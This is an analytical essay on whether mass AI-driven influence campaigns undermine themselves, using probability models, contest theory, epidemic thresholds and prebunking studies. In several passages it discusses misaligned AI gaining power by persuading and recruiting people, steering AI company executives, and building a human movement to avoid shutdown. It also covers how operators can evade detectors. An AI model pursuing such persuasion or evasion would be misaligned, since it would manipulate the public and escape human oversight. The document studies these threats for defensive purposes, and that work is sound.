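# Societal immune responses to floods of manipulative campaigns

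## Why the number of attempts may change the odds of each

An influence operation is a campaign that hides who is behind it in order to shape opinion or politics. Governments, parties and private firms ran such operations long before software could write a convincing post, and much of the cost was paying staff to write the messages, keep up the false identities and notice what worked. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI can lift the limits that relying on human staff put on cost, pace, and trial and error. Someone with good enough tools could then run thousands of campaigns at once, each with its own messages, identities and aim, and could accept nearly all of them failing.

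Whether that is a good plan depends partly on how everyone else reacts. A *societal immune response* is any change in the public, the platforms or other institutions that manipulation attempts trigger and that makes later attempts less likely to succeed. If the response is strong enough, flooding people with attempts is counterproductive.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

The case for flooding rests on one formula. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of any other. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

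1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1%, a thousand-to-one shot, the results look like this:

| Attempts (n) | Success per attempt (p) | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 99.3% |

Each campaign has the same chance of success, p, in every row. Evidence that most campaigns fail can help estimate p, but on its own it settles very little about the last column.

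The formula assumes that p stays constant as n grows. If a campaign that starts amid 5,000 others meets a warier public than it would have met alone, p depends on n and the table overstates the attacker's chances. Those chances would still be high after a modest fall in p. If p halved to 0.05%, 5,000 attempts would still have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Formal models are needed to work out how fast p would have to fall to offset the growth in attempts.

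It also needs the attempts to fail independently. Suppose all 5,000 campaigns create their accounts with the same software, and a platform learns to spot that software. They go down together, which is what *correlated failure* means. In the extreme case, where all the campaigns succeed or fail as one, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% however many there are, although each campaign's own odds are exactly what they were. (Defenders shouldn't be too pleased about this. In the one case in a thousand, they face 5,000 successes at once. The talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* concerns a danger of that shape, simultaneous failures across many AI systems rather than in a single one.)

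The many-attempts argument comes up mostly in writing about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Such a system might seek power by persuading and recruiting humans, and because software can be copied, each extra attempt would take little effort. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a disagreement about this between its author and a friend. The friend held that there is mostly an efficient market for power, and that society, unlike a computer, adapts to new exploits and pushes back while someone is hacking it. The author answered that human dictators have succeeded anyway. An AI could back many human proxies, then increase its support for the ones who make progress. It could also fail for years before finding an opening, as Lenin did before a war gave him his.

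That reply is the formula in words, with an improvement, since moving resources toward the promising proxies works better than making n blind draws. The friend is in effect denying that p is fixed. The historical examples don't settle the disagreement, because they show only that p is above zero for a gifted human in a crisis, not what happens to p when thousands try at the same time.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes something closer to one long attempt than to thousands of short ones. It imagines an AI that can shape beliefs at scale but would risk shutdown if it tried to seize physical infrastructure, so it first builds a movement of human supporters. The author concedes that the scenario depends heavily on there being roughly one leading AI. People may also be the ones seeking power, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how exclusive access to advanced AI could help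 a small group with political strategy and propaganda. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, guessed that such tools would improve slowly and that defenses would improve too, leaving public reasoning worse, but not massively worse. Campaigns by the thousand remain a projection. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's use of AI in real influence operations is documented but not yet widespread.

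### Five ways a flood could work against itself

Five mechanisms could lower p or make the failures correlated. They differ in who responds, how quickly, and whether anyone has to notice the manipulation first.

**Skepticism** is the response of ordinary readers and viewers. After seeing or hearing about enough fakes, people start to doubt the next thing they see, and this doubt probably builds over months and years. Some people also act on it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about "AI slop" (mass-produced, low-quality AI content), records users who mass-reported it, asked for their feeds to be reset, cancelled subscriptions or quit videos midway. They were reacting to junk in general, so this is only indirect evidence about political campaigns. Growing doubt can take the form of *discernment*, the ability to tell manipulative or false content from honest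 or true content, or *general skepticism*, which is lower belief in everything. Either one lowers p, but general skepticism also makes people less likely to believe honest messages.

**Platform enforcement** is the work of a small number of company investigators and their software. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls it *coordinated inauthentic behavior* when networks of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people, and it acts on that behavior rather than on what the posts say. According to Schroeder and colleagues, the usual trigger is activity so similar across accounts that independent users are unlikely to have produced it. Finding a network can be slow, but investigators can then remove every account they have linked, so this is the mechanism that could most obviously break the independence assumption. But the companies have mixed motives, because fake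 accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

In **prebunking**, researchers, governments, teachers or platforms warn people about a manipulation technique before an attack and show them a weakened example, so that they recognize the real thing later. The warning is prompted by a forecast or by analysis of an earlier campaign. Its speed depends on how soon the defenders identify the technique and how many people they can reach. *Proactive Defense* (2025) presents BRIES, a system that uses language models and software agents to generate such warnings and test them quickly. A warning about a technique could in principle weaken every campaign that uses it, including ones nobody has found yet.

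**Attention saturation** works without anyone defending against the campaign. People have limited time, so past some point added messages mostly take attention from other messages. This effect begins as soon as the volume is high enough. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, met a related limit in its large 2016 Twitter operation. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and a study cited by Schroeder and colleagues found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The cause there was concentrated exposure rather than full feeds, but it similarly shows that posting more need not reach more people. Schroeder and colleagues also expect that in a flood of AI-written posts, both users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would make it harder for newly created personas to get attention, and for ordinary people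 too.

**Rivalry** is the response of others who want the same followers or the same job, including incumbents, parties, churches and other manipulators. A competitor's gains trigger it, and its speed depends on how quickly rivals notice them, except where an election calendar determines the timing. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued in a comment that power over others is zero-sum, so if AI made everybody persuasive, more people would compete and power would spread more evenly. Another replied that a few owners of very expensive machinery might instead hold far more power than everyone else, who would be roughly equal.

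If 5,000 campaigns compete for one presidency, at most one can win, so their average success rate cannot exceed 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. Yet the chance that one of them wins could be anything up to 100%. Competition among manipulators lowers each one's odds, but the office is protected only if an honest candidate can win.

### How far the immune comparison holds

Research on manipulation often draws comparisons with health. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends "epistemic hygiene", habits that limit exposure to manipulation as public health measures limit exposure to disease, without requiring each person to identify every fake. Prebunking is also called psychological inoculation, a term borrowed from vaccination.

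The comparison is partly sound, because exposure does set off defenses at least some of the time, and those defenses do some harm to the society that mounts them. Schroeder and colleagues list several of the harms: people retreat from public forums into private groups, real users get mistaken for bots, and a government that holds tools for countering propaganda could turn them on dissent. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that if AI advisers are very capable, careful people who distrust them will work more slowly than those who don't, and may lose out as a result.

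Some operations aim to provoke the public's reaction to manipulation. Peterson (2022), in *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'*, reported the company's concern about efforts to create unjustified fears over the security of American elections. Such an operator may gain from being exposed, because it wants people to believe that manipulators are everywhere. Similarly, some infections do much of their damage through the body's own inflammation.

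The comparison fails in ways that affect the formula. A virus changes by blind mutation and selection, whereas the people behind a campaign can read the report that exposed them and plan around it. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) closely examines the changing operations of one campaign, Doppelganger, under the heading "Beyond Brute Force". Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train AI personas to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, and worry that they could feed false reports into shared warning systems to get legitimate opponents flagged. When blocked campaigns move to other methods, places or identities (*displacement*), a drop in p on one platform may come with a rise elsewhere.

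Unlike the parts of a body, which mostly work toward the same end, the members of a society also have conflicting interests in defending against manipulation. Domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading material, and they may not want strong defenses against techniques they use themselves. Even well-meaning defenders misjudge what counts as an attack. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives the example of platforms that, mistakenly in its author's view, took down posts about a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as conspiracy theory. A sudden burst of similar posts may come from a botnet or from many angry people.

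Measles usually leaves a person immune for life, but a warning about a propaganda technique works only if people remember it, and new voters arrive who never heard it. If the protection fades between campaigns, each attempt has a higher chance of success, p, when an attacker spaces the attempts out than when the attacker launches them all in the same month.

The comparison also assumes that the host detects the intruder. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* disputes this, arguing that the dangerous lie would come amid a long run of useful, accurate advice from the same assistant, and that a busy official would have no particular reason to single it out. Skepticism, enforcement and prebunking all depend on someone recognizing a technique or a pattern. If no one does, only saturation and rivalry remain, and a trusted assistant largely escapes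 saturation because it already has its user's attention.

### What counts as a success

None of this arithmetic means anything until p is the probability of something in particular. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

- *A view*: a real person outside the campaign's own accounts sees the message.
- *A changed belief*: that person still holds a different opinion some time afterwards.
- *A recruit*: the person does something for the campaign, such as giving money, labor or access.
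- *An office*: someone whom the campaign steers gains or keeps a position of formal power.

Most data on real operations sit at the first level because outsiders can observe it. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020), by the investigator Ben Nimmo, sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread across platforms and communities and into the press and policy debate. The scale is practical because investigators seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve, and they can use it without measuring any change in the targets' behavior. For the same reason, a high category is evidence only of reach. A low category can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* judges the scale well suited to operations that seek virality and less suited to others. A quiet effort to win over one minister's adviser, for example, would barely register even if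 it succeeded. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* points out a further difficulty, which is that frameworks use different terms for impact.

Evidence about beliefs can mislead. What people say right after a persuasive message is easy to collect, but *Risks from AI persuasion* separates beliefs that guide action from professed beliefs that mainly signal group membership, and suggests that professed beliefs are easier to shift and matter less. Simulations are even less direct evidence. *IO Factory* (2026) ran 13 matched pairs of simulations with 10,000 artificial civilians each, and added 1,000 campaign operators to one run in every pair. When the operators set out to lower trust in public institutions, trust fell 0.336 further, in the simulation's own units, than in the matched runs. The experiment shows that the software can run a campaign from start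 to finish and track its effects, but not whether real people would respond as the artificial ones did.

The power gained by changing people's beliefs also varies. The measured effects of propaganda cited in *Risks from AI persuasion* are mostly small, around one or two percentage points of vote share, usually after very light exposure. A shift of that size changes the result only when an election is close. Influence might also not require winning office. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* predicts many powerful attempts to shift what humans value before any AI could take over the world, and a lasting shift would count as a success for whoever wanted it.

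The level also determines whether "at least one success" is the right thing to calculate. A campaign is nearly guaranteed to get one view, but one view is worth almost nothing. Swinging an election usually takes thousands of changed minds in the same place at the same time, so the chance of persuading at least one voter is irrelevant. The formula is useful where a single success is enough, as with an office or one very well-placed recruit. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets, on the grounds that whoever controls those firms' models can reach almost everyone. An attempt to persuade one executive doesn't have to pass through a public feed, where most of the defenses against mass campaigns are.

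## Models of success when many campaigns run at once

If p halves over 5,000 attempts, the attacker still has a 92% chance, so an effective immune response has to be much stronger than that. A simple model shows how much stronger. Let success per attempt fall as a power of the number of attempts:

p(n) = p₀ · n^(−β)

Here p₀ is a campaign's chance of success when it runs alone, and β (beta) sets how quickly that chance falls as campaigns multiply. The chance stays constant if β is 0 and halves with each doubling of n if β is 1. The halving over 5,000 attempts corresponds to a β of only about 0.08.

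The expected number of successes is n times p(n), which is p₀ · n^(1−β). As long as p(n) is small and the campaigns succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is about

1 − exp(−p₀ · n^(1−β))

With p₀ at 1% and 10,000 campaigns, the results are:

| β | Success per attempt | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 100 | near certainty |
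| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

At β = 0.5, each campaign has a hundredth of the chance it would have had alone. Someone who followed a few of these campaigns would probably conclude that the defenses were excellent, even though the attacker is more likely than not to succeed at least once. The falling success rate cancels the advantage of running more campaigns only if β is at least 1, because below that the expected number of successes keeps rising with n.

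In practice, a β slightly under 1 can be nearly as good as a β of 1. To expect one success, an attacker needs 100 campaigns at β = 0 and 10,000 at β = 0.5, but 10^20 at β = 0.9, which is more than anyone could run.

This power law is only an illustration. No one has shown that real campaigns follow one, and some of the mechanisms below produce curves that stay nearly flat and then drop. The model is still useful for asking whether, under each mechanism, doubling the number of campaigns cuts each one's chance of success by at least half.

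Even when β is 1 and adding campaigns doesn't change the total expected number of successes, each attacker can gain a larger share by flooding. The n in the formula counts everybody's campaigns, so an attacker who runs m of them expects p₀ · m/n successes. An attacker with one campaign among 10,000 can add another 10,000 and raise their share of the expected successes from 1/10,000 to about half.

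### Splitting a fixed amount of attention

For exposure, β = 1 follows from arithmetic. Suppose a country's people view a total of V messages a day, and n campaigns each post one message into otherwise empty feeds. If the views are split equally, each message gets V/n. If a campaign's chance of success is also proportional to its views, then p(n) = p₀/n.

But real feeds also contain other messages. With B of them, each campaign gets V/(B + n) views. If B is a million, each campaign loses about 1% of its views when the number of campaigns grows from one to 10,000, and β is practically zero. Crowding becomes a defense only once campaigns make up a large part of what people see, and by then honest posts have lost the same proportion of their audience as each campaign has.

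Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, used three weeks of tweets from 2010 to estimate how likely Twitter users were to pass on a link they had received exactly once. For a user who follows f accounts, their fitted probability is 0.22 · f^0.21 / (f + 0.53), which is about 3.4% for someone who follows 10 accounts and 0.6% for someone who follows 100. They read the decline as roughly 1/f, which would be a β of 1, but for large f the curve falls as f^(−0.79). They attribute the difference to heavier Twitter use by people who follow more accounts, so β for crowding alone may be closer to 1.

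Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf (2014), in *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions*, found a less steady decline among 5.7 million Twitter users in 2009. The chance that a user retweeted an incoming tweet was about constant up to an inflow of 30 tweets an hour. Above that rate, it fell as the inflow raised to the power −0.65. Most users received far fewer tweets than that, and half received fewer than 50 a day.

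If these exponents also applied to success, 10,000 campaigns with a p₀ of 1% would have a 22% chance of at least one success at β = 0.65 and a 7% chance at 0.79. That assumption is doubtful, because both studies compared different people rather than the same people before and after a flood, and a retweet is neither a changed belief nor a recruit. Both also date from a time when Twitter showed posts in order of arrival, so they don't show how a modern ranking algorithm would divide attention among thousands of campaigns. Another finding was that overloaded users kept forwarding posts from much the same set of sources even as they followed more accounts, so an unknown account, such as a new fake persona, probably loses more from crowding than the average suggests.

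The equal split is the least realistic part of the derivation. Weng and colleagues (2012) simulated an alternative in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*. Their model, reviewed in *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), gives each user a screen with room for a limited number of recent messages and a limited memory of earlier ones. Users either post something new or repost something from the screen or memory. No message is better than any other, but a few spread very widely and most barely spread. *The origin of the criticality in meme popularity distribution on complex networks* summarizes the result as showing that limited attention and competition are enough to produce this lopsided pattern.

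Gleeson, Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, simplified the model enough to solve it mathematically. Each user's screen holds one message. At each step a randomly chosen user either posts something new or reposts the message on their screen, and the post replaces what is on their followers' screens. Once all the screens are full and new messages are rare, a message gains copies about as fast, on average, as other messages overwrite them. Under this balance a message usually dies out quickly, but occasionally one keeps spreading for a very long time.

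Their formulas can be used to work out what a flood of new messages would do. Take a network in which everyone has 10 followers, and count a message as a hit if users post it at least 1,000 times in all. The approximate results are:

| Share of posts that are new messages | Average posts per message | Chance that one message becomes a hit | Hits per 100,000 posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
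| 1% | 100 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.13% | 7 |

The average audience per message follows β = 1 exactly, since ten times as many new messages means a tenth of the posts for each. A message's chance of becoming a hit changes little between the first two rows (a β of about 0.2), so flooding produces more hits. That chance then falls about thirteenfold while the number of messages rises fivefold, so further flooding produces fewer. An attacker who needs one hit therefore gains from flooding up to a point and loses beyond it, and the average audience doesn't show where that point is.

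The pattern doesn't depend on one-message screens. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* adds long memories and differences in how active users are, fits the model to data, and still gets a few viral messages and a majority with modest audiences. Crowding might also shorten a message's life without reducing its peak audience. *Competition Dynamics in the Meme Ecosystem* (2021) suggests that memes have shorter lives when people create more of them, while *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* finds that the peak popularity of individual topics has stayed stable even as topics replace one another faster. A short life would hurt a campaign that needs months to change someone's mind, but not one that only needs wide attention for a day before an election.

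### Rivals for one office

Economists often model a fight over a single prize as a *Tullock contest*. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) traces the model to research on rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to win favors from the state rather than to produce anything. Each contestant's chance of winning is their own effort divided by the total effort of all contestants. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) includes a version for any number of contestants.

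If n challengers of strength 1 compete against an incumbent of strength 99, each challenger wins with probability 1/(99 + n), and some challenger wins with probability n/(99 + n).

| Challengers (n) | Each challenger's odds | Odds that some challenger wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 90% |

From the first row to the last, each challenger's chance of winning falls tenfold, and the incumbent goes from very likely to win to very likely to lose. By the last row, a new challenger mostly takes odds from the other challengers, and the local value of β, which is also n/(99 + n), has reached 0.9. A researcher who measured β then might find it reassuring, even though one of the challengers would already be very likely to win. So it matters how high the challengers' combined chance has risen before β gets close to 1.

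The result changes completely if the incumbent responds. If the incumbent's strength grows in proportion to the number of challengers, to 99n, the odds that some challenger wins stay at 1% however many there are. This is an expensive defense: 900 challengers with 900 units of strength between them would force the incumbent to find 89,100. It could happen if the flood alarms donors, allied parties and ordinary voters into rallying around whoever is in office. The model can't tell us whether they would. (Research on "density dependence", which asks how crowding affects the founding and failure of real organizations, is more direct evidence.)

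Another assumption is that odds are proportional to strength. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses a version for two contenders that raises each one's resources to a power γ (gamma) before comparing them. When γ is above 1, the contest favors the strong. If this version is extended to many contenders with γ = 2, the 900 challengers together have only an 8% chance of winning, because the incumbent's 99 units count as 9,801. Merged into one challenger of strength 900, they would win almost 99% of the time. With γ = 0.5, the separate challengers do better, with a 99% chance against 75% for the merged one. So whether many small campaigns beat one big one depends on γ, at least when the total resources are the same. If copying software makes the extra campaigns nearly free, an attacker may run them anyway.

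*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that when effort brings increasing returns, a contestant does best to stay out once the others' combined effort passes a threshold. In such contests, a flood would partly limit itself, since some manipulators would find it pointless to enter. But an honest newcomer with little money has the same reason to stay out, and might be the first to give up.

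### Enough resistant people to stop the spread

Some campaigns depend on people passing a message on, and here the models come from the study of epidemics. Let R be the average number of new spreaders that each spreader creates when nobody resists. If a fraction v of the population is fully resistant, each spreader creates only R(1 − v) new ones, and the message dies out when that number is below 1. The necessary fraction is therefore

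v > 1 − 1/R

It is a third of the population for R = 1.5, half for R = 2, four fifths for R = 5, and nine tenths for R = 10.

The less effective a warning is, the more people it has to reach. If it makes people 50% less likely to become spreaders, everyone needs it when R = 2, and when R = 3 the campaign spreads even if everyone has had it. In *IPSR Model* (Rai, Sharma and Meena, 2025), people who have had the warning can still become spreaders and can also forget it. The model's standard settings imply an R of 2.5 without prebunking. A warning that makes people 90% less likely to become spreaders must then reach two thirds of the population to stop the spread. If the warning only halves that likelihood, R is still 1.25 after everyone has had it.

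Forgetting makes this harder, because to keep two thirds of the population resistant, defenders have to reach the unprotected at twice the rate at which the protected forget. In the main simulation, people forget at twice the rate at which they get warnings, so without an outbreak the resistant share would settle at one third. Rai and colleagues start that simulation with 37% of the population resistant, and the outbreak is smaller but still happens. They chose these rates themselves and write that the real-world data needed to apply the model aren't yet available. The prebunking experiments measure some of the model's inputs, mainly the size of the effect and how fast it fades.

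The simple threshold also assumes that everyone has about the same number of connections. According to Wang and colleagues, the epidemic threshold can vanish on very large networks where a few accounts have vastly more connections than the rest. Immunizing people at random would then help little unless it reached nearly everyone or happened to include these hubs. They also point out that one contact is often not enough to win a person over to something like political information, so such campaigns are harder to spread than a cold. A flood could also lower R. *The Effects of Information Overload on Online Conversation Dynamics* (2019) cites work showing that overloaded people lose so much of what they receive that the epidemic threshold changes.

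If enough people learn from the flood itself, p(n) could fall suddenly. Campaigns that depend on sharing would do nearly as well as before until resistance reached the threshold, and then nearly all would stay small. But campaigns can get around the threshold by starting in many places. When each spreader creates an average of R new ones and R is below 1, each starting spreader still leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) spreaders in total, so 10,000 starting accounts at R = 0.9 would produce about 100,000 spreaders. Getting R below 1 therefore prevents runaway growth from a single post but does little to stop someone who can make a very large number of posts.

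### How long the response takes

Every response except attention saturation and the simplest kind of rivalry starts late. A campaign that doubles its audience every 2 days doubles 7 times in 14 days, and so grows 128-fold before a two-week response begins. If 100 people had seen it at the start, 12,800 have now. With a response time of 4 days it would have grown only fourfold. (No campaign doubles forever, because it runs out of receptive people, so the formula overstates growth over long delays.)

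Lag also changes p(n), because campaigns that start before the defenders react still succeed with the original probability, p₀. An attacker who starts 1,000 campaigns a day against a 14-day lag gets 14,000 attempts at p₀. If p₀ is 1 in 1,000, at least one of them is practically certain to succeed. With a one-day lag, the attacker gets only 1,000 such attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 63%. Attackers therefore benefit from launching everything at once when defenders react slowly, but fading protection gives them a reason to spread the attempts out. Which effect is larger depends on how the lag compares with the time protection takes to fade, and an attacker with reserves could launch one wave now and another after the public has forgotten.

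The best data on delay come from another kind of moderation, the removal of illegal content. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, analyzed removals that platforms reported to a European Union database in 2024. They estimated average delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They also simulated the spread of such content through a network of about 10,000 users taken from Twitter data. Removing the content after an average of nine hours or less cut its reach by at least 95%, and removing it after an average of one day cut it by about 60%. When the average delay exceeded 46 days, removal made practically no difference to how much was in circulation.

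These figures don't apply directly to influence operations. Most of the YouTube cases were copyright violations, and the platforms classify and report the content themselves. Truong and colleagues note that platforms usually act within a day of a notification, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone notices the content. That initial delay may well be longer for campaigns whose operators work to stay hidden. But taking down an influence operation can remove a whole network of accounts at once, while the simulation removes one message at a time.

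Delay may also matter less for what people believe than for how many of them see a message. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025) models an adversary who moves first and a defender who responds with a competing message. In the model, messages spread quickly but opinions change slowly, people lose interest in a message over time, and some hold on to their initial opinions. If real opinions change that slowly, a defender who responds too late to keep people from seeing a message may still keep it from changing their minds.

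### One discovery that ends many campaigns

Suppose that all the campaigns share a weakness, such as the same account-creation software. With probability q, a defender finds the weakness early and ends every campaign before any of them succeeds. Otherwise they proceed independently. The chance of at least one success is then

(1 − q) · [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The term in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the whole expression can't exceed 1 − q. If q is 90%, an attacker with a million campaigns has at most a 10% chance of success.

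An attacker can raise that limit by using unrelated methods. If a defender ends each of ten separate groups of campaigns with 90% probability, independently of the rest, at least one group survives 65% of the time. Ten independent methods may therefore help the attacker more than a million campaigns that all use the same method.

A flood might also raise q if each campaign carries a small risk, d, of leading investigators to the shared weakness. With d at 0.01%, p at 0.1% and all the campaigns running at once, the attacker's chance peaks at about 72% with 2,400 campaigns, then drops to 37% with 10,000 and to less than 1% with 50,000. This is the clearest case of a flood reducing its own chance of success, but it depends on the discovery coming before the first success. If the attacker instead tries one campaign after another and a success is permanent, the first success comes before the discovery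 91% of the time, because each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed as to lead to the discovery.

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether detectors trained on one state actor's accounts could spot another's, using 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had exposed between 2018 and 2021. They scored detectors on F₁, which combines the share of hostile accounts a detector catches with the share of its accusations that are right. Several standard detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 on the state actor they had trained on but only 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one, which is about as good as guessing on these tests. They transferred this poorly even though the operators in the archive weren't adapting to them. Transfer also tended to get worse as the behavior of two groups of accounts differed more. So q looks more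 like a property of each toolset than of the flood as a whole.

They then trained simulated operators and detectors against each other in turn. Operators rewarded only for engagement became easier to catch because they drifted toward the fast, emotional reposting that had led platforms to catch earlier campaigns. Those rewarded only for evasion became harder to catch. Operators rewarded for both had higher predicted engagement than those rewarded only for evasion, but their gain in survival was 3 to 12 percentage points smaller. If real operators face the same trade-off, the campaigns that survive in a flood would tend to have smaller audiences.

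The defenders improved as well. A detector trained against adaptive operators ranging from easy to hard missed 15% of the accounts run by such operators, compared with 43% for one trained only on the archive. On actors neither had seen, the first detector scored 0.81 and the second 0.62. That makes a general discovery more plausible than the first result suggests. But a predictive model, not people, supplied the audience's reactions in this race, and the better detector also wrongly flagged 10% of real accounts. On a platform with a million accounts, 1,000 of them hostile, it would catch about 850 hostile accounts and wrongly flag nearly 100,000 real ones. A platform would have to check the flagged accounts further before acting, which would take time.

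### Which parameters have measurements

Attention is the best-measured factor. The exponents of 0.65 and roughly 0.8 to 1 come from real behavior, but only from reposting on one platform before 2011. Estimates also exist for how long it takes to remove illegal content and how poorly detectors trained on one state actor's campaigns work on another's.

The values of R, γ and q in this section are all assumptions. R would vary by message and platform, and none of these sources measures it for an influence operation. To estimate γ for an election, researchers would need to know how much manipulative effort each side put in, and operators hide this. Estimating q would require knowing which campaigns shared tools, including those that were never found.

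No one has measured β for success itself, either. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) describes systematic modeling of these operations as "far from established". It also cites the European Union's diplomatic service, which counted 750 incidents of foreign manipulation in the year to November 2023, nearly double the year before. Such a count can't be used as n, because it omits undetected campaigns and can rise when defenders look harder. Without the true number of attempts, researchers can't calculate p for even one year, so they can't tell whether it halved when attempts doubled.

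## Experiments on prebunking and how long it protects

Researchers have run dozens of experiments that randomly assign people to receive warnings. The results supply some of the inputs that the epidemic model lacked, although researchers cannot randomly assign propaganda campaigns to countries to measure how often they succeed.

### From toothbrushing to fake headlines

The American social psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s. He worked with beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the benefit of brushing your teeth after every meal, because people who have never heard a belief attacked have had no practice in defending it. Some participants read arguments against the belief along with answers to them. When they later met a stronger attack, they held on to the belief better than people who had read only arguments in its favor. McGuire compared this to vaccination,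 in which a weakened germ prepares the body for a dangerous one.

In most current inoculations, a warning puts people on guard, and a refutation explains what is wrong with a weakened example, so they have an answer ready when they encounter real manipulation.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, report five experiments with 11,759 participants, the first of which is close to McGuire's method. Participants estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then read a misleading petition which suggested that scientists disagree. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80%. Among people who had read an inoculating message before the petition, it rose from 85% to 92%. (Since it rose rather than holding steady, the message probably taught people about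 the consensus as well as protecting them from the petition.)

That message would not help people resist a petition about vaccines. Many researchers have therefore turned to teaching people the techniques that many false stories share. In the browser game Bad News, players spread misinformation on a simulated social network and learn six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and polarization, by using them. Short videos can teach one technique at a time, such as using emotional language to steer people away from the facts.

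Technique warnings are also practical against a flood of campaigns, because nobody would sit through a separate warning for each of 5,000. But Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warnings about specific content had larger effects.

A campaign can also exploit people's existing trust in a source. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) found that people were more easily misled by false stories from publishers on their own political side. Playing a prebunking game made them better at telling true stories from false ones, whichever side the publisher was on.

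### Better judgment or more doubt

*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a preprint, combines 40 studies from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 participants. In the short term, people who had received a prebunk found misleading content less credible (d = 0.35) and said they were less willing to share it (d = 0.23), where d is the difference between group averages in standard deviations. If 30% of unwarned people would believe a false post, and strength of belief follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.35 would reduce that to about 19%, a cut of just over a third. An attacker with 5,000 campaigns could withstand even a halving of p.

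Lower belief in false posts could come from better judgment or from more doubt about everything. Take someone who reads 100 true posts and 100 false ones:

| | True posts believed | False posts believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any training | 70 | 30 |
| After training that improves discernment | 70 | 20 |
| After training that only adds doubt | 58 | 20 |

A researcher who looked only at the false posts couldn't tell which training the person had received. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of training with signal detection theory. Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory came from studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. It assumes that each post gives the reader some impression of truth, that true posts give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader believes any post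 whose impression exceeds a personal cutoff. Discernment is the distance between the average impressions that true and false posts give, and bias depends on where the cutoff lies. In the table, that distance is about 1.05 standard deviations before training and 1.37 after the training that improves discernment. It stays at 1.05 after the training that only adds doubt, because that training raises the reader's cutoff without changing the impressions.

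When people rate posts on a scale, researchers can measure discernment with the AUC, which is the chance that someone rates a random true post above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. This measure doesn't assume that ratings follow a bell curve.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied these methods to five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. Here are some of their results, with a bias score that rises as people become readier to call things false:

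| Data | Participants | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad News players, 2019 study | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News players, 2020 study | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Tetris players, 2020 study | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |

The 2019 players improved slightly, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspect that the choice of headlines explains even that improvement. One of the two true items was that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. The news had covered this so heavily that a game was unlikely to make players doubt it. The false items, such as a delay to the next season of *Game of Thrones*, were more obscure. The 2020 study used true items about as obscure as the false ones, and its players came to doubt both. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mainly make people call more things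 false.

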